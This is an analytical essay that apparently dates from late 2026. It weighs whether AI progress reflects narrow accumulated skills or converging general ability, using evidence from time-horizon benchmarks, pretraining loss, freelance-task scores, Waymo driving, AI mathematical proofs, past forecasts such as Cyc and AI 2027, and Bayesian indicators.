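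Two reanalyses suggest how far to trust the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for uncertainty in how long people need for each task changed the doubling time by less than 10%. However, a systematic error as large as the differences between people would make the horizons themselves too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Lengthening the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than lengthening it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases, so a straight line on METR's graph doesn't mean that difficulty has risen at a steady rate.

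#### Differences between domains

In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR compared software with other kinds of task. Horizons in mathematics, science questions and programming contests were similar in length to those in software and growing quickly. Horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require operating a computer by looking at the screen, but they were growing at a similar rate. Tesla's driving software improved much more slowly, at about 0.6 doublings a year.

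A gap of 40 to 100 times is between five and seven doublings. If horizons double every seven months, computer use was three to four years behind software and was not catching up. Both hypotheses can explain this parallel growth. A shared ability may be improving performance in every domain from different starting points, or developers may be working on every domain at once.

Tasks without a checkable answer distinguish the hypotheses better, because reinforcement learning is hard to apply to them. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes much longer tasks and some that depend on judgment. In one, models designed new AI tests for METR's staff, who considered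 none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

The models lag on these tasks but have improved. METR rated models' test designs "clearly below the bar" a year earlier and rates those of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar". That is some evidence of transfer, unless developers have found a way to train models on such judgments directly.

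AI performance on work inside AI companies also lags behind benchmark performance. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared 80% horizons estimated from benchmarks with figures that OpenAI and Google published for their own staff's tasks. The benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. He also found that OpenAI's in-house horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend implied.

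Some of that gap comes from the comparison itself. Naam extrapolated the benchmark figures from the Epoch index. Besides differing in length, employees' tasks are less tidy than METR's, and a good result may depend on knowledge of the company that the instructions leave out. Passing a test can also be a lower standard than satisfying a colleague. According to a March 2026 entry in METR's *Notes*, maintainers of open-source programs would reject about half of the AI agents' code changes that pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark.

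### The record of pretraining loss

Before developers train a language model to hold conversations or reason, they train it to predict the next token of a text. *Pretraining loss* measures how badly it does this. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains that the loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. If a model gave three such tokens probabilities of 50%, 25% and 80%, the negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, and the loss is 0.77.

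In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the prediction losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of its own code. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) writes that AI may look from afar like a set of techniques aimed at specific capabilities. He thinks those techniques mostly harness an intelligence that comes from a much simpler process, training one predictor on a very large body of data.

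This is close to the convergence hypothesis. But one simple training process can teach a network many separate things, as the quantisation model assumes, so the simplicity of the process doesn't show whether the network has learned one general ability or many separate ones.

Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's models. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. The typical probability that a model gave to the correct next token therefore rose by 2% a year before the change and by 17% a year after it. The speed-up is between four and ten times, depending on how one fits the lines, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

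Accumulation alone predicts a smooth power law relating loss to the amount of data and the size of the network. A plot of loss against time can still bend, because loss falls faster whenever a company enlarges its models faster. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that this is what happened when OpenAI, after failing to scale up its pretraining for about two years, solved the problem and applied two years of delayed improvements at once.

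The older part of the record fits that account. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years apart. The sevenfold figure therefore compares a recovery with a period of little progress. He also mentions possible flaws in the measurement, including the small sample and a change in how OpenAI's models divide text into tokens. In addition, the test uses OpenAI's own code, which a model trained on more code in a similar style would predict better without improving at anything else.

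Techkoll reports that neither the Epoch index nor METR's own index changed trend when the loss began to fall faster. Capability scores should have jumped then if the faster fall in loss reflected a jump in general ability. METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use a long written answer. Improvements in that skill raise scores on most tests without changing the loss, so could have kept the indexes rising while the loss was nearly flat.

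GPT-4o and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 had about the same loss, but Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives their capability scores as 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning after pretraining. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's losses in reply to OpenAI and stressed that loss does not depend on this later stage. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though the change is less clear than in OpenAI's.

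The bend therefore favours neither hypothesis. It would support convergence if the new models were also much better at predicting unfamiliar kinds of text in fields where OpenAI had added no data. The comparison between GPT-4o and o3 slightly favours accumulation, because much of the gain in those years came from training on checkable tasks and progress on WeirdML V2 did not speed up.

### Paid projects and driverless cars

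Benchmark designers usually choose tasks that are easy to mark, which may not be the tasks customers pay for. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025) introduced a benchmark that gives AI agents real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video animation and game design. Human judges decide whether a client would find the result at least as good as a professional's. At first, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3% at high effort, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each reached about 21%.

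The Epoch index gives a rough check on whether agents improved at paid projects as they improved at other tasks. When the best agent scored 2.5% on these projects, the highest index value was about 150. GPT-6 Astra scored 21% with an index value of 169. A curve of the kind Epoch uses, drawn through those two points, predicts 33% for Fable 5.2, which has an index value of 174 and scored somewhat higher than predicted. Performance on paid projects therefore seems to reflect the common factor, though with so few points the agreement could be luck.

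The rise is hard to explain by a few special cases, since the projects come from many trades. But an agent could score 41% by completing some of the projects in every field, or by completing nearly all of them in some fields and none in others. Systems A and B in the second section have these two profiles, and only scores for each field and difficulty would distinguish them.

Driving shows more clearly how a good average can coexist with strange failures. Waymo, the driverless taxi company, analysed more than 270 million miles of driving up to June 2026 and found that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. On November 11 California barred its cars from freeways after several drove into a closed construction zone. One tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Fortune reports both the analysis and the ban in *Waymo says its robotaxis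 crash far less than humans...* (November 2026).

The two findings don't conflict. Waymo says the incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so they would not have affected its injury statistics. They were also rare. A situation that arises once in ten million miles would have come up only about 27 times in the record, so a car could mishandle it every time and still have an excellent average. A human driver who had never encountered a closed freeway would probably understand what a row of patrol cars meant.

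After the ban, Waymo suspended driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year, but kept giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets. A company can restrict its cars to places where their skills cover most of what they will meet. This kind of business can succeed under the accumulation hypothesis, but each extension, such as to freeways, brings its own rare cases. By the end of November the company had issued two safety recalls, and one still had no fix, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (November 2026).

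### Proofs of famous problems

Nobody can train a model on the solution to an open problem, so when a model solves one, it succeeds on a case it wasn't prepared for, at least in that sense. In November 2026, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the points where a certain function equals zero, which govern how the prime numbers are distributed. On December 2, Anthropic published a solution to the invariant subspace problem, signed by its model Claude.

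That problem concerns operations that transform a space, such as by stretching or rotating it, while keeping straight lines straight and the origin fixed. The operations must also never stretch anything by more than some fixed factor. The problem asks whether every such operation on an infinite-dimensional space of a kind called a Hilbert space maps some smaller part of the space into itself, as a spinning globe's rotation does with its axis. The part must be more than a single point and must include its own boundary. Claude's paper proves that the answer is no by constructing an operation without any such part.

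*Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, December 2026) reports that an internal Anthropic model found the argument, the company's researchers confirmed it, and a formalized version passed computer proof checkers. Techkoll also reports that a few days later OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved the smooth Poincaré conjecture in four dimensions, a famous question about the shapes of spaces. These results come from number theory, analysis and topology, so AI's success in mathematics is not limited to one branch.

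A proof checker can verify that an argument is correct, but not that its central idea is new. For the invariant subspace problem, mathematicians already knew what kind of object to look for, because Per Enflo and Charles Read had built similar counterexamples in other infinite-dimensional spaces in the 1970s and 1980s. Claude's paper is five pages long, compared with about 100 for Enflo's. Such a short proof may contain a new idea or combine known tools in a way that people had missed.

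Mathematicians have had only days or weeks to study these proofs. Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, critics of the AI industry, argued in MIT Technology Review that the mathematical results of summer 2026 were less novel than they looked. They wrote before the results of November and December, which are harder to criticize in this way because the problems are old and famous, and many experts had already tried the obvious combinations.

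Even a proof that uses only known ideas would count against a strict version of the accumulation hypothesis, because the system had to find the right combination of ideas without anyone preparing it in advance. Whether a proof meets Benson-Tilsen's demand for interesting new concepts takes longer to assess, because it depends on what mathematicians do with the proof.

Mathematics also suits AI unusually well because a system can fail 10,000 times and still solve the problem if a checker can pick out one correct attempt, whereas a driverless car has to get it right the first time. The proofs therefore show how good AI's best work can be, while *Humanity's First Exam* and Waymo's construction-zone failures concern how badly it can do on an ordinary task.

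### Judging research proposals

There is no quick way to check whether a problem was a good one to work on. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton showed models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked which proposal in each pair was better. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. Sarah Wang repeated the test with three newer models in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...* (November 2026). Two scored close to the 50% expected from guessing, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below 50%.

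With 92 pairs, guessing would produce scores with a standard deviation of about five percentage points. The earlier 60% is therefore only two standard deviations above chance, and the apparent decline since then may be noise. The 17-point gap between the best model and people is harder to attribute to noise. People's rate of 77% suggests the labels are partly a matter of opinion, but a model with good judgment should still be able to match that rate.

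If skill at solving problems carried over fully to judging which ones are worth solving, models this strong in mathematics should have done much better. The accumulation hypothesis explains the result more easily, since a program can reward correct proofs but not good taste in research. However, METR found that models have become better at designing tests of AI, which also takes research judgment. This improvement suggests that some of the skill is transferring, though more slowly than skill at checkable work is growing.

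## Predictions already tested and indicators to watch

A prediction made in advance is harder to reinterpret than a test score, because people can decide what a score means after they have seen it. Several people have predicted whether accumulated competence turns into general capability, and the computer scientist Douglas Lenat staked most of his career on the claim that it does.

### Cyc

In the 1970s Lenat wrote the Automated Mathematician, a program that created mathematical concepts by varying the ones it had. It rediscovered prime numbers and then stopped producing interesting concepts. Lenat concluded that such programs stall because they contain too little knowledge, and in 1984 he began Cyc, a project to enter the missing knowledge by hand. His staff used a logical language that a program could reason with to record facts too obvious for an encyclopedia, such as that a person has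 to be awake to eat.

Lenat expected people to enter Cyc's initial knowledge by hand. Once Cyc knew enough to understand ordinary text, it would read for itself, and people would mostly answer its questions. He hoped to reach that stage by the mid-1990s. He expected that Cyc would eventually know what people know and could then learn more only by doing research. The reasoning was sensible. Someone who knows a subject finds the next sentence about it easier to understand, so each addition to Cyc should have made later ones easier.

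In 1986 Lenat estimated that Cyc would need at least 250,000 rules. By 2017 it had about 24.5 million, roughly a hundred times as many, though that count includes many simple facts. Yuxi Liu's 2025 history of the project gives final totals of about 30 million entries, 2,000 person-years of work and $200 million. That comes to about $7 and seven minutes of work per entry.

Cyc never reached the point of learning largely by itself. It had paying customers, including the Cleveland Clinic, which used it to answer researchers' questions about patient records, but engineers had to add specialised knowledge for such uses. They also wrote more than 1,000 separate reasoning modules for particular kinds of question, because a general method of logical deduction was too slow with so many facts.

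Lenat was right that a system able to read would learn far faster than one that people had to fill by hand. Language models later learned from vast amounts of text, but without the hand-entered foundation he thought they would need. Cyc is therefore strong evidence that a collection of facts does not become general just by growing large, but weak evidence about networks that learn in another way. The number of entries rose for decades despite the failure, so it was a poor indicator. The effort needed to add each new subject would have been a better one, because Lenat's plan required that effort to fall steeply.

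### Benson-Tilsen's list

In July 2025, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen listed three things that language models probably would not do "in the next few years". That period is not over, but all three predictions are specific enough to check.

#### New mathematical concepts

The first item was that a model would not come up with many concepts on its own that mathematicians find as interesting and relevant as their colleagues' concepts. Demski disagreed about where training on proofs would lead. He expected that, to keep improving, a model would eventually have to invent new abstractions while working on a problem.

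One result from 2026 comes close to what Demski expected. A set of whole numbers is *primitive* if none of them divides another, as with 4, 6 and 9. GPT-5.4 Pro proved a conjecture about such sets that Paul Erdős and two colleagues had made in 1966. Since 1935, mathematicians had approached problems about primitive sets by translating them into probability in a particular way. The model instead weighted each number by the von Mangoldt function, which is log *p* for a power of a prime *p* and zero otherwise. The weights of a number's divisors add up to its logarithm. For 12, the divisors 2, 3 and 4 contribute log 2 + log 3 + log 2, which is log 12.

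Jared Lichtman, who had worked on the problem for years, compared the proof to a chess opening that people had overlooked out of habit. He, Terence Tao and several colleagues then developed the method, with further help from AI, and used it to prove another conjecture from 1966. They also found a short proof of a theorem that had taken Lichtman four years to prove.

Mathematicians thus took an idea from a model and applied it elsewhere, which goes beyond the model solving a problem. But the prediction still stands. The von Mangoldt function dates from the 19th century, so only its use here was new, and one such case is far from "many". OpenAI's Noam Brown also said in August that the company's Astra model was not building new branches of mathematics, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Month AI Conquered Math*.

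Benson-Tilsen has since said that he expects models to form some new concepts of a limited kind, and that he would be surprised only if they formed large numbers of concepts as useful as human ones. He has also warned that "a concept mathematicians find interesting" may be a poor category, since AI might produce some without coming much closer to general intelligence. That caution is reasonable for a handful of examples, but applying it to hundreds would make his prediction untestable.

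#### Insightful science

The second item was that a model would not do "insightful science on its own". Whether that prediction has failed depends on what counts as "on its own". A roundup by Anthropic (2026) describes a physics paper about an amplitude, a quantity physicists use to calculate how likely particles are to interact in a certain way. The physicists chose the problem, and a model found a simple formula hidden in their complicated expressions. The roundup notes that the physics would have been interesting without the simpler formula, though the formula made further calculations possible. It leaves open how far this division of labour extends when the expressions have less algebraic structure.

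Later in 2026, models found the central arguments for some of the year's famous proofs. Benson-Tilsen's prediction has therefore failed if mathematics counts as science and a scientist can work on a question someone else chose, but not if the scientist must also find a question worth asking.

The evidence on how well models choose research questions is mixed. In the TASTE experiment, models did little better than chance at picking the research proposal that experts preferred. But *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) cites preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts on a test of research taste. P-Zero used tasks with checkable answers, while TASTE relied on experts' opinions. We would expect this gap if models learn judgment mainly on tasks that a program can grade.

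Back of Mind's *it's in the literature* reads the recent proofs as filling gaps in what mathematicians have already written. It calls this really impressive but doubts that it will transfer well to other sciences. Demski had discussed a similar limit in 2025, called *deductive closure*, which is everything that follows from some combination of existing knowledge. A model that reached it could settle many open problems without a new concept, so the number of famous problems solved cannot show whether models are creative in Benson-Tilsen's sense.

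#### Less training data

The third item was that no model would match the language models of 2025 with 300 times less training data. Benson-Tilsen later thought he should perhaps have said 1,000 or 3,000 times. He meant a model trained on ten times as many books as a well-read person has read by age 40.

Rough arithmetic supports his larger figures. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 models, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens. Someone who reads a book a week from age 10 to 40 reads about 1,560 books, or some 200 million tokens at 130,000 per book. Ten times that is 2 billion tokens, which is 7,500 times less than Llama's training text. A total 300 times less than Llama's would be 50 billion tokens.

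Demski's main counterexample was the BabyLM Challenge, in which researchers train language models on about as much text as a child encounters. They reached roughly the level of GPT-2, a 2019 model, by adjusting the network's design and repeating the text more often. Demski had once thought that networks need so much data because they memorise many cases where a person forms one generalisation, but the challenge changed his mind. Benson-Tilsen replied that GPT-2 is much worse than a current model. The experiment shows that some of the data used to train earlier networks was unnecessary, but nobody knows whether the same methods would reduce the data needed at a much larger scale.

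No developer has published a model that meets even the 300-fold condition, so this prediction stands too. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because companies with plenty of text have had little reason to try. Anyone who tries will have to exclude text written by other language models from the training data, because a small model can learn a lot from a larger one's explanations, and the larger model's training data should then count as well.

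### *A Bear Case*

In *A Bear Case*, Thane Ruthenis made a broader set of predictions in March 2025 and put the probability of the overall picture at about 80%. Ruthenis argued that a language model is competent at a set of isolated problems whose solutions appear in its training data, and at close variants of them, and that people think models generalise further because they underestimate what the data contain. This view is close to the pure form of the accumulation hypothesis.

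| Prediction | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Models after GPT-4.5 will bring subtle improvements and meaningless jumps on benchmarks | Wrong. The best result on paid freelance projects rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in 13 months |
| Reinforcement learning will make models reliable in fixed settings, and they will fail outside them | Too strong. Models completed private games they had not seen, though they may have practised on similar ones |
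| Reinforcement learning will not generalise much beyond work that is easy to check | Partly right. Tasks that need judgment lag, but METR found improvement on some of them |
| Reports of AI producing innovations by itself will prove misleading or cherry-picked | Wrong in mathematics, open elsewhere |
| Evidence will have ruled out the rival views by the end of 2025 | Wrong |
| In the 2030s language models will be useful tools, and AGI will need a different approach | Too early to judge |

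Ruthenis's forecast about pretraining held up better than the first row suggests. It concerned much larger models, and OpenAI's prediction losses barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Most of the improvement in those years came from reinforcement learning, which Ruthenis expected to help only in narrow settings.

In the essay, Ruthenis mostly expected models to beat FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems with checkable answers, by the end of 2025. The best models were then still solving fewer than half of its problems. Yet within months models were proving conjectures that specialists had tried and failed to prove. Ruthenis had expected models to succeed at exams before they succeeded at research, but the two happened at almost the same time.

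Ruthenis also said in advance that if AI "solved" mathematics, that might invalidate the other predictions. AI had not done so by August, when Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026) judged AI models to be "nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians". The proofs of November and December have brought AI closer to that condition, so Ruthenis now has a reason to be less confident.

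A sceptical reader commenting under the essay proposed harder tests, such as having models play new games against average people, find and complete jobs on freelance websites, or enrol at a university and try to graduate. The commenter suspected that nobody ran such tests because the models of the time would be hopeless at them. Researchers have since built ARC-AGI-3 and the Remote Labor Index, which closely resemble the first two. Models have improved quickly on both, which mostly counts against the sceptics.

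The mathematician Daniel Litt also changed his mind. In March 2025 he bet that by 2030 AI would not be able to autonomously write papers as good as the best few of 2025 at a cost comparable to a human expert's. He gave three-to-one odds, which implies he was at least 75% confident. By February 2026 he expected to lose, according to Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026). He had predicted in Epoch AI's interview *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time* only that models would resolve "mildly interesting" conjectures within a year, perhaps with a million attempts at each.

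### *AI 2027*

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates programming and then AI research itself. The group has graded its own forecast several times:

| Date | Source | Result |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) | Measured progress at about 65% of the predicted pace |
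| August 2026 | *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* | About 70% to 90% of the predicted pace |
| November 2026 | Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* | AI's contribution to research speed five months ahead of the scenario, if METR's estimate is right |

At 75% of the predicted pace, a year of the scenario takes 16 months, which is close for such a detailed forecast. *AI 2027 Tracker* (2026), an outside scorecard from April, rated 27 of 53 predictions as confirmed, ahead of schedule or on track. It rated four as behind, 13 as emerging and nine as not yet testable.

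The August update also found clear misses. Contrary to the scenario, China had not merged its AI projects, and a survey measure of public attention to AI had not risen. The group had lowered its estimate of how much AI was already helping programmers when the scenario began.

The November result is the least certain. METR estimated that AI progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as its historical rate and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues convert this into a speed-up due to AI of 1.7 times (2 to the power of 0.8). METR would not have been surprised by an overall rate between 1.3 and 3 times normal, which converts to a speed-up due to AI of between 1.2 and 2.4 times.

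Other comparisons favour people who expected fast progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own from March 2025. The general public and superforecasters, who have strong records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress most. AI experts also underestimated it, while company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd suggests that reading a leader's "six months" as six to 18 months would have worked well.

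These results show who was right about the pace of progress, but they are weak evidence about its cause. As Demski summarised the argument of *AI 2027*, models need only keep improving at the skills that speed up AI research, and the lagging skills can catch up later. Models could improve in this way by accumulating special-case competence.

The group's simplest calculation also doesn't depend on whether skills carry over from one kind of work to another. If AI makes programmers *u* times as fast, the model assumes that *u* − 1 doubles at a steady rate. In the August update, one forecaster's central figures were *u* = 2 at the start, a doubling time of five months, and *u* = 20 at full automation of coding. Raising *u* − 1 from 1 to 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. *AI 2027* can therefore be more accurate than *A Bear Case* about the speed of progress without refuting its claim that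 AI competence is isolated.

### Seven indicators

To learn how progress happens, forecasters need quantities on which the two hypotheses disagree.

| Quantity | Accumulation predicts | Convergence predicts | Where data exist | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope of accuracy against training similarity | The slope stays steep, and new versions improve because more cases are familiar | The slope flattens as unfamiliar cases improve | Protein models, and language models with public training text | A poor measure of similarity, or unfamiliar cases that are also harder |
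| Cost of adding each new task family to a fixed standard | About constant, apart from cheaper computing | Falls with each family added, even an unrelated one | Developers' budgets and sales of training environments, mostly private | Automated practice that is cheap but narrow, or easy families added first |
| Share of a fix that carries over to related failures | Close to zero | Close to 100% | Go programs, and some records of software agents' errors | A developer who quietly trains on the relatives too |
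| Examples needed to learn an unfamiliar task | Hundreds or thousands | A few, as for people | ARC-AGI-3 and the BabyLM Challenge | Earlier practice on similar tasks |
| Skills combined before success falls below half | About the number combined in training | As many as the error rate on single skills allows | Skill-Mix, OMEGA and experiments with invented functions | Instructions that name the skills to use |
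| Gain in a domain left out of training, as a share of the gain elsewhere | Close to zero | A large share | Experiments on open models, and tests that developers neglect | Related material that stayed in the training data |
| New concepts that other researchers adopt | Few, however many problems AI solves | Rises along with the number of solved problems | Later papers that use an AI's idea | People who pick one good idea out of thousands |

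Each indicator currently leans one way, though often on little evidence. A forecaster should settle in advance what would reverse it:

| Indicator | Current lean | Result that would count against that view |
|---|---|---|
| Training similarity | Accumulation, from drug-binding models | A new version does much better on unfamiliar cases without having trained on anything closer to them |
| Cost per task family | Accumulation, weakly | Developers stop buying practice material for new fields, and models improve there anyway |
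| Carry-over of fixes | Accumulation, from Go | Training against one kind of ring protects a Go program from every newly trained attacker |
| Examples needed | Convergence, from ARC-AGI-3 | Models need many times more attempts than people on tasks that no generated practice resembles |
| Combined skills | Convergence, when the instructions name the skills | Strong models still fail at three or four reliable skills when they must choose them unaided |
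| Left-out domain | Accumulation, weakly | A field that a developer verifiably excluded improves as fast as the rest |
| New concepts | Accumulation | Mathematicians regularly build on AI-made definitions in work on other problems |

#### Cost and repairs

Developers' spending on training for specific tasks is one indicator to watch. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel described a supply chain of companies that build practice environments, where models learn skills such as using a web browser or writing financial models in Excel. He argued that this preparation is pointless if models will soon learn on the job as people do. Spending on it therefore suggests that developers do not expect such learning soon.

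The inference is imperfect, because a developer might buy environments for the general habits that models learn in them. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Patel has since changed his view and now expects superintelligence by 2030. Patel's indicator still works if someone measures the cost of each new field instead of total spending.

It is easier to measure how much a repair improves performance on related cases. Suppose a bookkeeping agent misreads dates written with the day first and so mishandles 60% of foreign invoices. The developer trains it on such invoices, and the failure rate there drops to 5%. On foreign contracts, which also failed 60% of the time, it drops to 49%. That is an 11-point improvement on contracts against 55 points on invoices, so 20% of the improvement carried over. Testers should write the related cases before the repair and keep them from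 the developer, who could otherwise patch those cases separately and make the result look like generalisation.

#### Combinations

A fair test of combined skills has to allow for ordinary mistakes. If a model applies each skill correctly with probability *p*, and its mistakes are independent, it succeeds on *k* skills together with probability *p*^*k*. This falls to one half when

*k* = ln 2 / (−ln *p*)

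If each skill succeeds independently with probability *p*, the success rate on tasks that need all of them falls to half at about 13 skills for *p* = 0.95 and about 69 for *p* = 0.99. A model that is 95% reliable on single skills but fails most tasks that need five has a problem combining or choosing skills. If it doesn't fail most tasks until they need about 13, it has no special difficulty combining skills, and its developers need only make each skill more reliable.

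#### Leaving something out

Leaving a single problem out of training is easier than leaving out a whole domain. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes First Proof, a February 2026 challenge that gave entrants a week to solve ten research-level questions with AI. The mathematicians behind the challenge had found the answers but not published them, so no model could have memorised them. But every entrant's model had trained on a great deal of other mathematics, so success on such questions shows generalisation within mathematics and doesn't test transfer to another field.

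*Hurtling through 2026* (2026) gave about an 80% chance that AI would at least match an ordinary ten-year-old at Pokémon or a comparably hard video game. The developer could not fine-tune the model for the game, and the supporting software had to be generic. Without those conditions, a developer could meet the prediction by preparing for that particular game. Outsiders can inspect the software, but they have to take the developer's word on the training.

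Even a cooperative developer would find it hard to decide what to remove from the training text. Benson-Tilsen suggested removing every mention of angular momentum, a measure of rotation. He would be impressed if the model could then answer questions about it from a few examples. On reflection, he found the experiment poorly defined. Physicists now express angular momentum with the cross product, a way of multiplying vectors that mathematicians developed much later. Leaving the cross product in would give the model a large hint, but removing it would also remove much of modern physics. A practical field, such as the repair of one kind of machine, may be easier to exclude than a concept with roots in many subjects.

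#### Counting concepts

Counting new concepts has misled people before. In 1984 Lenat and John Seely Brown acknowledged that Lenat's Automated Mathematician, which had seemed to invent number theory, owed much of its success to its programming language. Small random changes to a definition in that language often produced another meaningful piece of mathematics. The program did much worse on subjects that the language fit less well.

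Benson-Tilsen makes a similar point about present systems. A short script could print thousands of definitions of the form "a space in which every part with property P also has property Q", and some would be new and useful. The count should therefore include only concepts that the system itself identified as worth pursuing and that researchers then used on problems the system had not been working on.

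Benson-Tilsen also thinks benchmarks in general are poor evidence of general intelligence, because they mostly consist of short, similar tasks with clear feedback. He proposes instead a rough rule that a current AI's performance can have at most two of three properties: it is interesting, meaning new and useful; it is better than people's; and it reflects an understanding that applies across domains. AlphaZero's chess and the 2026 proofs both have the first two, so his rule would fail if the understanding behind one of those proofs also helped the model in an unrelated science.

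### How far each result should move an opinion

Suppose an observer gives each hypothesis a 50% chance before a developer releases a new model. Bayes' rule says to multiply the odds by the ratio of two probabilities, the chance of the observation under convergence and its chance under accumulation. With invented probabilities, the results are:

| Observation | Chance under convergence | Chance under accumulation | Ratio | Belief in convergence afterwards |
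|---|---|---|---|---|
| The total benchmark score rises | 95% | 90% | 1.06 | 51% |
| A left-out domain gains at least half as much as the others | 60% | 10% | 6 | 86% |
| The left-out domain gains less than that | 40% | 90% | 0.44 | 31% |

A higher total barely helps distinguish the two hypotheses because both predicted it, and Benson-Tilsen's missing update rests on the same point. The result in the left-out domain is informative whichever way it goes. Even an observer who gave convergence a 10% chance would raise that to 40% after a large gain there, but only to 10.5% after a rise in the total.

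Benchmark scores tend to rise together, so ten rising benchmarks add little evidence beyond the first. Multiplying their ten ratios of 1.06 would give a combined ratio of about 1.7 and raise the 50% belief to 63%, which is too high.

The mistake is worse with strong evidence. Suppose a model does well in three left-out domains. Multiplying 6 by itself three times gives odds of 216 to 1, or a belief of 99.5%. Now suppose the developer may have trained the model on hidden practice material that covers all three. The probabilities for a single domain can stay exactly as in the table:

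- Under accumulation, there is an 8% chance of hidden practice, in which case the model does well in all three domains. Otherwise it has about a 2.2% chance in each.
- Under convergence, there is a 50% chance that the model's general skills reach all three domains. Otherwise it has a 20% chance in each.

The chance of three successes is then 50.4% under convergence and 8.0% under accumulation. The ratio is 6.3, so belief in convergence rises to 86%, almost the same as after one success. The second and third domains add almost no evidence because hidden practice would explain all three results.

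The observer would learn more by auditing the training data for that practice. Suppose the practice is equally likely under both hypotheses but affects the scores only under accumulation. If the audit rules it out, a single success has a 60% chance under convergence and 2.2% under accumulation. The ratio becomes about 28 and the belief rises to 97%, so one test with an audit gives far stronger evidence than three without.
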